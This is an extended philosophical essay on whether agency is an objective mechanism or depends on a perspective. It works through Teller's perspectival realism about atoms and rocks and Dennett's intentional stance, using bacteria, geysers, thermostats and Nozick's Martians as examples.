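# Is agency relative to a perspective or an objective mechanism?

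## The question and the distinctions it needs

An agent is something that acts, rather than something in which events merely happen. People are the standard example. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which other things count as agents, such as dogs, bacteria, robots or software. Underlying this is a disagreement about what sort of fact agency is. Some hold that a thing is an agent because of how it is built, so science could discover agency much as it discovered how the heart works. Others hold that calling something an agent is a way of describing it that is useful for some purposes, and that someone with other purposes could do without it.

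*The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning 2019) compares a person who stands up with Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone. We can explain either event by describing parts and what they do, such as nerves and muscles in the person, or hot water and steam under pressure in the geyser. But the person also has a reason of her own for standing up, such as wanting to offer someone her seat, while the geyser's eruption has only causes. In Winning's terms, both behave, but only the person performs an action.

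Winning argues that being a mechanism does not distinguish the geyser from the person, because a person's physiology constrains what she does just as fully as a toaster's wiring constrains the toaster. Some philosophers disagree, either because they credit agents with a special power to cause actions, over and above any chain of events, or because they think acts of will have no cause at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports that most philosophers of mind and action accept neither view. If the majority is right, the person and the geyser are both mechanisms, and the difference between them has to lie either in how the person's parts work together or in how we describe her.

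Reasons make the problem harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists reasons, inferences and arguments among things that are not mechanisms. A mechanism in the brain may carry out reasoning, but one thing is a reason for another because of a logical relation between them, and a list of causes, however long, doesn't obviously contain such a relation. The best-known attempt to connect reasons with causes is the causal theory of action, which holds that beliefs and desires are reasons that also cause what we do.

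### Three claims about dependence

People who say that agency is "relative" may mean any of the following.

1. Which concept of agency we use depends on our interests.
2. Which explanation of a thing's behaviour is best depends on our interests.
3. Whether the thing is an agent at all depends on an observer, or on a standpoint that an observer takes up.

The claim about observers is radical, and it does not follow from the claims about concepts and explanations, which hardly anyone would dispute.

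Concepts of agency differ in breadth. In the broadest sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, anything that affects something else acts on it, so a geyser is an agent with respect to the people it soaks. In the sense most common among philosophers, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which rules out the geyser and probably bacteria. Barandiaran and colleagues define an intermediate concept, minimal agency, in which a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They think bacteria qualify. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency, so the choice of starting concept affects what one can go on to study.

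Still, a bacterium can be an agent under one definition and not under another without changing in any way. In the United States, nineteen-year-olds are old enough to vote and too young to buy beer. Legislators chose both age limits and could have chosen others, but those choices don't affect how old anyone is. Similarly, it may be that our interests determine what we mean by "agent", while only the bacterium's properties determine whether it meets that definition.

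Explanations also vary with people's interests. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) use the heart as an example. A step-by-step account of how it works would fill a book, covering fluid flow through elastic vessels, muscle chemistry and nerves. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood takes one sentence, and that is often all anyone needs. Yet Bourrat and Barron think the heart is a poor candidate for having goals of its own, since it cannot keep itself going unless a surgeon or a body puts it in exactly the right place. They therefore ask separately whether a system could have goals and whether explaining it by goals is useful, and they find examples of every combination of answers.

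| | Explanation by goals | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for having goals | A cheetah hunts in order to get food | How a bacterium regulates its genes |
| Poor candidate | A gene "tries" to make copies of itself | A standard biochemical pathway |

If the usefulness of a goal-based explanation were enough to show that a system has goals, the gene would belong in the same row of the table as the cheetah. Bourrat and Barron call the cheetah only a *candidate*, though, and take no position on whether it really has goals. Their test also requires someone to decide what counts as a system's normal environment, and they admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. They do show that a goal-based explanation can be useful even when the system has no goal.

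Concluding that something is an agent because it is best explained as one requires the further premise that being an agent is nothing more than being usefully explained as one. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as rational, comes close to supplying that premise. Most defenders of the causal theory would reject it, because they require the right internal states as well as successful predictions. So the premise is part of what the two sides dispute, and it does not follow from the observation that explanations serve purposes.

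Differences in where observers see agency are also a poor argument for the radical claim, because people can see agency where there is none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as characters with motives, but nobody concludes that the shapes really had them. *Agent tracking*, a work on how people identify living and social agents, separates the mechanisms that produce real agents from those that make observers experience agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha similarly distinguishes the idea that organisms are real agents from the idea that they merely act as if they were.

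Suppose two biologists agree on a definition of "agent", want the same kind of explanation, and know all the same physical facts about a bacterium. If they can still disagree about whether it is an agent without either being mistaken, then its status depends on a standpoint, as the radical claim requires.

Abel and colleagues (2025) do make a claim this strong in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They list four properties that an agent must have and argue that checking for any of them requires a prior commitment, which is chosen arbitrarily. They call the set of commitments a reference frame. One commitment concerns where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Another concerns what counts as "meaningfully" pursuing a goal. A critic could answer that spelling out "meaningful" is just choosing a concept, which would reduce this part of the argument to the harmless claim about definitions. The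 choice of boundary is harder to dismiss in that way. Winning also goes beyond the claim about definitions. He holds that on many of the definitions in use, any line between agents and everything else depends on a perspective, even after one has settled on the definition.

### What "objective" can mean

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects in a footnote that, on Abel and colleagues' view, agency belongs to the perspective and not to the system, so it cannot be an objective feature of anything. Whether that follows depends on what "objective" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

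"Objective" can mean independent of any mind. Old Faithful would erupt even if no one had ever lived. This sense needs care when the subject is agents, because the person's reason for standing up depends on her own mind. If that counted against its objectivity, no fact about anyone's psychology would be objective, and the question would be settled from the start. The sensible requirement is independence from everyone *else's* mind. Winning states it this way, saying that agents must exist independently of other minded beings. The person has her reason for standing up whether or not anyone else on the bus notices.

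"Objective" can also mean that all observers agree. Agreement and independence from observers can each occur without the other. Everyone agrees on what a ten-pound note is worth, and it is worth that much only because they do. Conversely, blood circulated throughout the about fourteen centuries when European physicians believed that the body used it up and made more.

People can agree about something even when it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and everyone can accept both figures once the frames are specified. The footnote's objection therefore needs more argument. But a defender of frame-dependence who uses this comparison has to say exactly what the frames are and how judgements about agency change from one to the next, as physicists can for speed.

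The remaining sense is that of a natural kind, a grouping we find in nature rather than invent. Gold is the usual example. All samples of gold have the same atomic structure, which explains why they share a density, a melting point and a resistance to rust. Weeds, by contrast, are real plants that we group together because gardeners don't want them. On one influential account, a natural kind in biology or psychology is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. If agents were such a kind, one mechanism, or one type of mechanism, would explain why goal pursuit, flexible behaviour and the other properties we associate with agency tend to occur together. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms notes that some philosophers deny that there is a single correct level of detail at which two mechanisms count as the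 same. If they are right, the number of kinds we find may depend on how much detail we consider.

A thing can be objective in one of these senses and not in another. Winning, for example, bases his whole account on the assumptions that agents are real, rather than useful fictions, and that "agent" is not a natural kind. He thinks most other writers quietly relax one of these assumptions when it becomes inconvenient.

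### Discovering a mechanism

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. It needn't be a machine or have a purpose, so a geyser can be a mechanism. The pumping of the heart illustrates what it means to discover a mechanism.

Investigators start with the phenomenon that blood leaves the heart under pressure and moves around the body. They then look for the parts (chambers, valves, muscular walls), what each part does, and how the parts are organized to move the blood. The order of contraction matters, and so do the valves, which open only one way. William Harvey, who published his case for the circulation of the blood in 1628, estimated how much blood the heart expels at each beat and multiplied that by the number of beats in half an hour. The total was more than the entire body contains, so the same blood had to be coming back.

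Researchers learn much of the rest by intervening on the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general strategies: removing a part to see what fails, stimulating a part to see what changes, or setting the whole mechanism going to see what the part does. In the heart, damage to a valve lets blood leak backwards, an electrical pacemaker can raise the rate, and running upstairs makes the muscle contract harder and faster. The results count as discoveries largely because any of these tests could have come out differently.

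Interests still matter, because an investigator has to choose which phenomenon to explain. The heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, and someone who wants to explain the noise will focus on the closing of the valves and leave out much that matters for pumping. But being interested in the noise does not make the valves its cause. On this mixed view, our interests determine which question we ask, while the correct answer depends on the causal structure of the world. The encyclopedia describes a view of this sort as something like the default among philosophers who study mechanisms.

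Both sides of the dispute over agency accept that a hare fleeing a fox has circuits for detecting predators and for running, and that biologists can find them. They disagree about what it adds to say that the hare is trying to escape. In Quanta Magazine, the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco calls talk of an organism's decisions a convenient and compact way of referring to the mechanism that determines its behaviour. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell replies, in effect, that the organism itself acts, for its own reasons, and is a real cause of change in the world. More measurements of the hare may not settle this, because DiFrisco and Mitchell could agree on all of them.

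Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientifically respectable account of agency must meet two conditions. It must find a place for agency in the causal order, and it must show that explanations cannot do without agency. Both conditions seem necessary. The heart's pumping clearly has a place in the causal order, but no one thinks this makes the heart an agent. A purpose-based explanation may be useful without being indispensable, and may be useful even for things that have no purposes.

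### The main positions

Five answers to the question recur in the literature.

- Agency is a useful fiction: we describe things as agents because it helps us predict them, much as Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats the study of agency as a search for effective modelling strategies and not for inherent properties.
- Agency is a real pattern, that is, a regularity that allows a shorter description of what a thing does than a list of its movements would, and that is there whether or not anyone notices it.
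- Agency is real within a perspective: some things truly are agents, but only given a standpoint, which on Winning's version can be the agent's own.
- Agency is a causal organisation, a particular way for parts to work together, which investigators can find or fail to find in a given system.
- Agency, at least as a property of all living things, is a confusion to be dropped, since according to DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, there is no evidence that the idea can advance experimental research, and feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

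Some of these views are compatible. Winning holds that an agent is a mechanism, that it exists as a real pattern, and that its status as an agent depends on a perspective. DiFrisco and Gawne do not dispute agency in human beings, who can say what their goals are.

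## Atoms, rocks and colours: Teller on partial representation, and agents seen the same way

In *Pan-Perspectival Realism Explained and Defended*, the philosopher of physics Paul Teller argues that all our knowledge of the physical world, including our knowledge of rocks, comes through partial and inexact schemes of representation, but is still knowledge of the world. Each scheme describes part of the world with its own categories and simplifications, for example by treating a gas as a swarm of tiny balls. If Teller is right, calling agency relative to a way of describing things does not by itself imply that agents are less real than rocks.

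Teller develops a view that Ronald Giere set out in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. Giere took colour vision as his model. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, some have two, and many birds have four, so they see the same berry differently, and each sees it from some point of view. Giere thought that scientific instruments are similar, because each responds to only one kind of input and its output depends partly on how it is built. He extended the idea to theories, arguing that a claim made within a theory is only secure where the theory's assumptions hold. He still called this a kind of realism, since such claims are the most reliable that people can produce. In a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (edited by Massimi and McCoy, 2020), Teller admits that Giere's argument for calling the view realism is thin and tries to supply a better one.

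### From atoms to rocks

A scientific realist about atoms holds that atoms exist and that our best theories describe them more or less correctly. On this view, the word "atom" has an extension, a set of things to which it applies, and the set isn't empty. Teller calls this referential realism. It requires something to settle which things belong to the set, and it can fail in two ways. People may have settled what a word would apply to, but nothing of that kind exists, as may be true of magnetic monopoles (particles with only one magnetic pole). Or people may never have settled what the word applies to, because there were too many options and nothing forced a choice. Teller thinks "atom" fails in the second way.

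Ions, which have gained or lost electrons, show why it is hard to define an atom. If an ion is an atom, it is unclear why a bare nucleus, which has lost all its electrons, isn't one too. If an ion isn't an atom, table salt isn't made of atoms, because it is made of sodium and chloride ions. Teller (2017), in *Role-Player Realism*, adds that if an atom must have a full set of electrons bound to its own nucleus, hardly anything except the noble gases contains atoms. In a water molecule, for example, the electrons form a cloud around all three nuclei. When a gas is partway to becoming a plasma, in which electrons have come loose from their nuclei, nothing determines which parts of it are still atoms. Some quantum field theorists say there are no particles of any kind.

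Teller agrees that a careful definition would remove the puzzles, as a chemist may reply. But he argues that several different definitions would work and that none is uniquely correct.

"Mass" has a similar history. Newton treated mass as a fixed amount belonging to a body. In special relativity the distinction between mass and energy breaks down, in general relativity mass-energy has no precise location, and in quantum field theory mass varies with the strength of an interaction. Relativistic calculations do give almost the same results as Newton's at speeds far below that of light, but Teller doubts that such connections show that physicists were describing one thing all along with increasing accuracy.

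Hoefer and Martí (2020), in *Realism, reference & perspective*, defend a different account of how such words work, something like the causal-historical theory, on which a word refers to whatever its users were in contact with when they introduced it, however badly they described it. Dalton and Bohr could then have held very different beliefs about the same atoms. This answers the worry about changing theories well, and Hoefer and Martí think their account raises problems for perspectival realism. It helps less with ions, because a chemist who points at a lump of salt and names its smallest parts "atoms" has pointed at ions, nuclei and electrons all at once, and pointing doesn't determine which of these the word refers to.

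Teller argues that observation, like theory, gives us simplified models. Instrumentalists roughly give up on atoms and fall back on things we can see: they treat theories as tools for predicting observations, and they assume that observation puts us in touch with definite objects. Physicists joke about modelling a cow as a sphere, and the joke works because anyone can see that a cow isn't one. But according to Teller, looking at the cow gives us another simplified model, which our visual system builds.

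Suppose you hold a rock on Monday and a friend holds one on Tuesday. Usually it is obvious whether they are the same rock. But a strict answer would require the rock to have exact boundaries in space and time, and it has none, because it sheds grains whenever someone handles it. The Eiffel Tower has no exact boundaries either. It is unclear whether the tower includes a flake of paint that has nearly come off, or the concrete that supports its legs.

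David Lewis made the point with a cat called Tibbles. If Tibbles has a thousand loose hairs, there are at least 1,001 lumps of matter, each missing one hair or none, that could reasonably count as Tibbles. Lewis proposed that a sentence about Tibbles is true if it is true of every candidate. Teller rejects this because no one could specify which candidates to include. A defender of Lewis might answer that we can know "Tibbles is on the mat" is true of every candidate without listing them. Teller's argument would still hold, because it depends only on there being nothing that singles out one lump as what "Tibbles" refers to.

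Teller argues that we plainly know things about rocks, so if we know them through simplified models with no exactly specified object behind them, that kind of knowledge is good enough to count, and we can have it of atoms too. He doesn't conclude that there are no rocks. To show how an inexact description can still be faithful, he imagines a world of continuous stuff, very dense in some places and almost absent in others, with density changing steeply at the edges of the dense places. People who described that world as containing separate objects with sharp edges would be very slightly wrong about the edges but right about almost everything they cared about.

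Teller has two replies to the worry that this leaves us with nothing except our own representations. First, we have very little control over how our representations turn out, so something independent of us must be constraining them. Second, when we see a rock, we have a picture of it and also expect that it has a back, that it will feel heavy when lifted, and that it will hurt to kick. Any of these expectations can turn out to be wrong.

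### Semantic alter egos

Suppose John is 179 centimetres tall. "John is exactly 180 centimetres tall" is precise but slightly false, while "John is about 180 centimetres tall" is imprecise but true. Teller calls such a pair semantic alter egos. The two are interchangeable for someone choosing a bicycle for John, but neither is accurate enough for a doctor checking whether he has shrunk by a centimetre since last year.

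We can therefore trade inaccuracy for imprecision. In *Rise, and (Impending) Fall of Physics Fundamentalism*, Teller compares this to smudging the mistakes in a sharp but inaccurate picture until it is blurred but no longer wrong. "Water is H2O" remains true because both "water" and "H2O" are a little imprecise. If we try to make the statement more precise, the complications of water chemistry make it false.

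The method also explains how scientists can use models that contradict each other. Engineers who study flow treat water as a continuous medium, while physicists who study heat treat it as a collection of separate particles. Water can't be exactly both, but the two descriptions are compatible if we take them to mean only that water is very like a continuous medium in how it runs through a pipe, and very like a collection of particles in how it stores heat.

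Some schemes are still better than others. In *Making Worlds with Symbols*, Teller says that one scheme improves on another if it works at least as well across a wide range of practical concerns and better in some respects. The case is stronger if the new scheme also explains why the old one succeeded and failed where it did. Statistical mechanics, for example, explains why an older theory of heat that ignored molecules worked so well.

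### Weight and colour

Teller uses weight to explain how a relation can look like an intrinsic property, which is a property that a thing has by itself. A person's weight is the gravitational pull on her from some other body, usually the Earth. It equals her mass multiplied by the local strength of gravity:

- On Earth, a person with a mass of 70 kilograms weighs about 70 × 9.8 = 686 newtons.
- On the Moon, the same person weighs about 70 × 1.62 = 113 newtons.

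A person's weight is a relation between her and the Earth. Because nearly everyone stays on Earth, the Earth's part in that relation rarely changes, so we stop noticing it and talk as if her weight belonged to her alone.

Neither figure is subjective. A scale on the Moon would read 113 newtons whether or not anyone looked at it. "She weighs 686 newtons" is incomplete until we name the planet. The statement is also one of Teller's imprecise truths, because gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator. She would weigh about 688 newtons at the North Pole and 685 at sea level in Ecuador.

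Colour works the same way, with many more hidden terms. The colour we see when we look at a red car depends on the car's surface, the light that falls on it, the things around it, and a great deal of processing in the eye and brain, but we see red as a property of the car. Treating it that way causes no trouble while those conditions stay fairly stable, but it can when they are unclear. In 2015 millions of people argued over whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold, apparently because they made different unconscious assumptions about the lighting.

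Weight and colour are both relational, but the hidden term in weight is a planet, whereas the hidden terms in colour include a perceiver. Showing that a property is relational is therefore not enough to show that it depends on anyone's point of view.

### The bacterium as an agent

In these works, Teller does not apply the account to the question of what makes something an agent, so extending it to agents goes beyond what he argues there. He did write about action in one paper, but on a different problem, raised by the philosopher John Perry.

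Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. Many philosophers concluded that no third-person description can replace the thought "it's me", and that agents need such thoughts to act. Teller (2012), in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, imagines coloured robots on a grid surrounded by mirrors. A notice tells the red robot to move. Each robot that reads the notice stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors for a stamping robot, and moves if that robot is red. The red robot therefore moves, although nothing in its programming corresponds to "I".

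Teller calls what the robots do "robot-action" and leaves open whether machines can truly act on their own. He then argues that a properly designed robot really does act, at least as a proxy for its designers, who interpret its workings as deliberation. That would make the robot's status as an agent depend on its designers. But the argument requires a designer, so it doesn't extend to a bacterium.

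Semantic alter egos are more useful here. An example is the statement "the bacterium is an agent", said of a cell swimming towards sugar. In the precise idealisation, the bacterium is a single individual with a sharp boundary, and it always makes the move that best serves its goal of reaching food. This is false, because bacteria often head the wrong way for a while, and it is unclear whether the enzymes a cell releases to digest food outside its wall are part of it. The imprecise counterpart is that the bacterium is much like an agent in how it finds food. It moves under its own power and adjusts its movement to its surroundings in ways that tend to keep it alive.

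A microbiologist can use either version to predict where the cells in a dish will gather, but will need the chemistry to disable a protein and so stop them swimming.

Another of Teller's examples fits the biologist's situation well. He imagines creatures who have a theory of temperature but don't know that their world is made of moving particles, or that temperature fluctuates slightly as a result. Nothing in their world is exactly what they mean by "temperature", yet they know a lot about heat. Similarly, perhaps nothing inside a bacterium is exactly what we mean by a goal, but someone who talks about its goals still knows a lot about what it will do.

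However, the imprecise statement may be true only because it is so vague. With enough latitude, a geyser is "much like an agent" too. Teller allows the trade only when the precise statement is not too inaccurate. We can measure an error about John's height in centimetres, but there is no agreed scale for how far a bacterium falls short of an ideal agent. The imprecise claim about the bacterium is therefore not very informative unless the person making it specifies how the bacterium resembles an ideal agent.

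What we are holding constant is also less obvious for agency than for weight. One candidate is the environment. Swimming towards sugar benefits the cell because sugar is food. But bacteria also swim towards some useless chemicals that resemble food, and in a dish containing only such a chemical, this gains them nothing. If being an agent means behaving in ways that serve one's own survival, then agency is a relation between the cell and its surroundings, and we assume its usual surroundings when we call it an agent. Agency would then be relational in the way weight is, with no observer involved.

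The timescale is another candidate. Over a hundredth of a second, a bacterium's path doesn't look like the pursuit of anything, but over several minutes the bacterium clearly drifts towards the sugar. Both descriptions are correct, and neither depends on who is watching.

For the radical claim, the most important candidate for a hidden term is the interests of the person describing the cell, because if they are one, agency depends on an observer. The colour example suggests a test. We know that colour depends on a perceiver because we can keep the car and the light the same, change the perceiver, and get a different colour. Agency would depend on the describer's interests in the same way if two biologists could agree on the definition, the timescale and the facts, differ only in their interests, and reach opposite verdicts that were both correct. It is hard to think of such a case. On the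 weight model, interests only pick the hidden terms, such as which planet is meant.

### One word, several kinds of agent

*Role-Player Realism* suggests a different way to understand the word "agent". Teller calls "atom" an open-ended kind term, meaning that competent speakers have a little freedom to adjust what counts as an atom, as long as they can still understand each other. He thinks it is false that the word covers a single kind of thing in all its uses. But it may well be true that, for each of many uses, real things play the part of atoms, such as ions in one use and nuclei in another. He calls this second claim role-player realism.

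"Agent" looks at least as open-ended. An economist may count a firm as an agent, a microbiologist may count a bacterium, and a criminal lawyer may require a person who understands what she is doing. Firms, people and bacteria all exist, and each could count as an agent in its own setting, but no single kind covers them all. This would fit Winning's view that agents are real although "agent" is not a natural kind.

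But Bourrat and Barron's gene that "tries" to copy itself is a problem for this approach. Genes exist, and in some evolutionary arguments they play something like the part of agents. If that were enough, they would be agents under role-player realism, even though they are poor candidates for having goals. To avoid this, a role-player realist has to say whether the part requires actually having goals or only behaving as if one had them, which is the original question again. Teller has doubts about the approach even for atoms, because it seems to need precisely defined things at the most basic level to play the parts, and there may be no such things in physics.

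### What follows if rocks are no better off

If rocks depend on a scheme as much as agents do, then our knowledge of agency does depend on a scheme, but this is not special to agency. So we can't dismiss agents as mere ways of describing things just because talking about them involves simplifying and choosing categories, since the same argument would dismiss rocks.

The view doesn't help us decide whether a bacterium is an agent and a geyser isn't, though, because we describe both through inexact schemes. Critics of biological agency such as DiFrisco and Gawne could accept everything Teller says about atoms and rocks and still argue that the scheme of agents and goals is a poor one for studying bacteria.

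Anyone who thinks agency is relative in a way that rocks are not therefore needs a further argument. One possible argument is that the two schemes differ in how widely they work. Treating a rock as a single lasting object is accurate enough, in Teller's words, "for just about every purpose outside the philosophy seminar room", while treating a bacterium as an agent works for some purposes and gets in the way of others. But this difference is one of degree, since talk of separate atoms also gets in the way for some purposes in chemistry.

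Teller also distinguishes schemes that nature builds into us from schemes that scientists construct. We can't easily stop seeing rocks as objects, but we can choose whether to use the particle model of matter. We see people and dogs as agents about as automatically as we see rocks as objects, while calling bacteria agents is closer to a theory. The fact that we apply a scheme automatically is little evidence that it is accurate. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film, for example, saw motives in moving triangles.

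Teller's point about expectations helps explain what went wrong with the film. Seeing something as an agent partly means expecting that it would have acted differently if things had been different. If the triangle were chasing the circle, it would change course when the circle did. But the animators fixed each shape's path separately, so moving one would not have affected the other. The bacteria, however, do change direction if someone moves the sugar. The view therefore gives us some ability to distinguish good uses of the scheme from bad ones. But this test isn't enough to identify agents, because a river also changes course when someone dams it.

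### Partial or perspectival?

Several realists accept much of what Giere and Teller say about science but reject their conclusion. They think that our knowledge is partial, in that each model captures only some aspects of a thing, and that calling it perspectival adds nothing true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* points out that perspectivism has no agreed definition, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

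Anjan Chakravartty has argued that supposedly perspectival facts are ordinary facts about how things behave in different circumstances. A car's paint looks red to most people in daylight and looks different to a dog. Both facts are true of the paint at once, and no one has to take up a perspective to make them true. Margaret Morrison has raised a different worry. Physicists describe the atomic nucleus with many models that rest on incompatible assumptions. Some treat it as a drop of liquid and others as a set of shells. She argues that if each model is correct only within its own perspective, we learn nothing about what the nucleus is like, and perspectivism amounts to instrumentalism.

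Votsis (2012), in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, thinks perspectivism is harmless if it says only that different representations capture different features of the same thing, as a road map and a rainfall map of Wales do. It would be threatening if there were always rival representations of the *same* feature that fitted the evidence equally well. Votsis thinks no one has shown this, and he suspects that the threat is a version of an old problem for realists, that evidence may not be enough to choose between theories.

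Giere says it is not objectively true that the sky is blue, only that it appears blue to normal human trichromats, meaning people with the usual three kinds of colour receptor. Votsis answers that the second statement is as good a candidate for objective truth as any, and that a colour-blind person or a Martian could accept it. Once the perspective is part of the statement, the statement no longer depends on one. The same move would turn "the bacterium is an agent" into "the bacterium is an agent given this boundary, this timescale and this definition", which would be plainly true or false, like a statement of someone's weight on the Moon.

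Votsis adds that a contribution from the observer or instrument need not be a distortion. Humans can't sense gamma rays, so we can learn about them only if a detector converts them into something we can sense, such as an image or a set of numbers. Such contributions would be a problem for realism only if they always distorted the result so badly that we could learn nothing about the world from it, and he knows of no argument that they do.

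Giere replies to the point about the sky that one can move a perspective into the statement, but one makes the new statement from within some broader perspective. "Trichromat" is a term from colour science, which is itself a set of simplified models. In a line that Teller quotes in Massimi and McCoy, Giere writes that "multiplying perspectives does not eliminate perspectives". This shows that we never reach a statement free of all assumptions. But Votsis grants that we always use some concepts and instruments, and points out that some may still describe the world more correctly than others. Giere needs to show that the remaining assumptions make the truth relative, and it isn't clear that he does.

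Teller's better reply starts from the realists' admission that even our best theories are only approximately true. Any two things are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless others, so calling a statement approximately true tells us little until someone specifies which respects matter and how close is close enough for the purpose at hand. Both depend on our interests. Teller argues that to specify them is to specify a perspective, so an ordinary realist who thinks carefully about approximate truth has already become a perspectivist.

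The premise is right, but a realist can resist the conclusion by repeating Votsis's move. Whether a centimetre matters depends on why one wants to know John's height. But once someone has chosen a margin of two centimetres, whether 179 is close enough to 180 no longer depends on anyone's purposes.

Teller replies to Morrison's worry about incompatible models by saying that the models of the nucleus are in the same situation as the models of water. A nucleus is like a drop of liquid in some ways and like a set of shells in others. This is a sensible answer, and it means that we do learn about the nucleus. But it treats the models as complementary, which is what Votsis calls the harmless form of perspectivism.

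The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. In *Referential and Perspectival Realism*, Teller (2018) tries to ease the tension between Giere's view and traditional realism, and he concedes a great deal to realism. In his *Understanding Perspectivism* chapter, he heartily accepts that things are one way and not another. He thinks we need perspectives because the world is far too complicated for us to describe exactly, a human limit that he thinks might one day change. In their introduction to the volume, Massimi and McCoy similarly warn against taking perspectivism to mean that perspectives shape the facts.

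Applied to agents, Teller's realism makes our *knowledge* of them perspectival, but it gives no reason to think that whether a bacterium is an agent depends on anyone's standpoint. Abel and colleagues hold that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They can't support this with the argument from atoms and rocks, which would work just as well if every bacterium either was or wasn't an agent regardless of frame and we were bad at telling which.

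## The stockbroker and the thermostat: Dennett on treating things as rational

Daniel Dennett's reason for bringing in an observer applies to agents but not to rocks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that whether something has a belief is an objective matter, but that we can find out only by treating it as a rational agent and seeing how well this strategy predicts its behaviour. He writes mostly about believers, but the account covers agents too, because anyone who predicts behaviour from beliefs assumes that the believer acts on them.

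### Three ways to predict

We can predict what something will do by working out what it is made of and what is affecting it, and applying the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. A cook takes it when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long. In principle it works on everything, but the calculation is usually too complex to carry out.

The design stance is quicker. You ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This fails when the clock breaks or conditions are strange. You have to go back to physics to predict what the clock will do if someone fills it with liquid helium.

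We take the intentional stance by assuming that a thing is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants given what it believes. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to it the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. You probably don't know how many people in the last room you sat in wore glasses, though you could easily have counted, because the number didn't matter to you. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a hallucination that makes a man think there is a snake on the next barstool.

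The strategy works on people nearly all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. It also works a little on clams, chess computers and apple trees. A gardener in an area with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking another.

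Dennett claims that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He doesn't try to separate the real believers on this list from the things we merely treat as believers.

Dennett's criterion seems to count everything as an agent. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as rational gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. But this test depends on what we can already predict, which varies from person to person. An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, while someone with less technical knowledge may find it helpful to attribute them. A clever enough engineer might understand us in the same way, and then we would be agents only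 to observers who needed to attribute beliefs to us to predict what we do.

### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who are superb physicists. They see Wall Street as particles, and they can calculate days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the Dow Jones average, without needing to think of any stockbroker as wanting anything.

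Dennett replies that Martians who see only particles would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Each of these events would be an order for 500 shares, but the Martians would have no reason to group them together.

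The grouping also supports predictions. Suppose Mrs Gardner answers the phone to someone she calls "dear", learns that he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian could predict this only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking at a junction five miles off that prevents a collision. It can't see how the human made the prediction without those calculations.

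So we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is a fact about the broker, just as a bridge can bear ten tonnes even if no lorry ever crosses it. This meets the requirement that an agent's status not depend on anyone else's mind. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) takes Dennett further and concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Rohin Shah replies by asking why the stance should keep working in new situations. But *True Believers* rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

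Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who competes with a human at prediction is already treating the human, and itself, as a rational being. Dennett thinks that any creature that observes and predicts must take the intentional stance towards itself. This raises the question of whether an agent always needs an observer, even if only itself.

### From a thermostat to a person

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. He also admits that this credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so its "beliefs" are barely about anything.

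He then imagines improving it. Engineers give it an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job, so its internal states become more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks there is no single point at which it starts to have real beliefs, and that people are much further along the same scale. He adds that nothing simple could pass a purely behavioural test in as many situations as a person does, so passing it that widely takes complex internal machinery.

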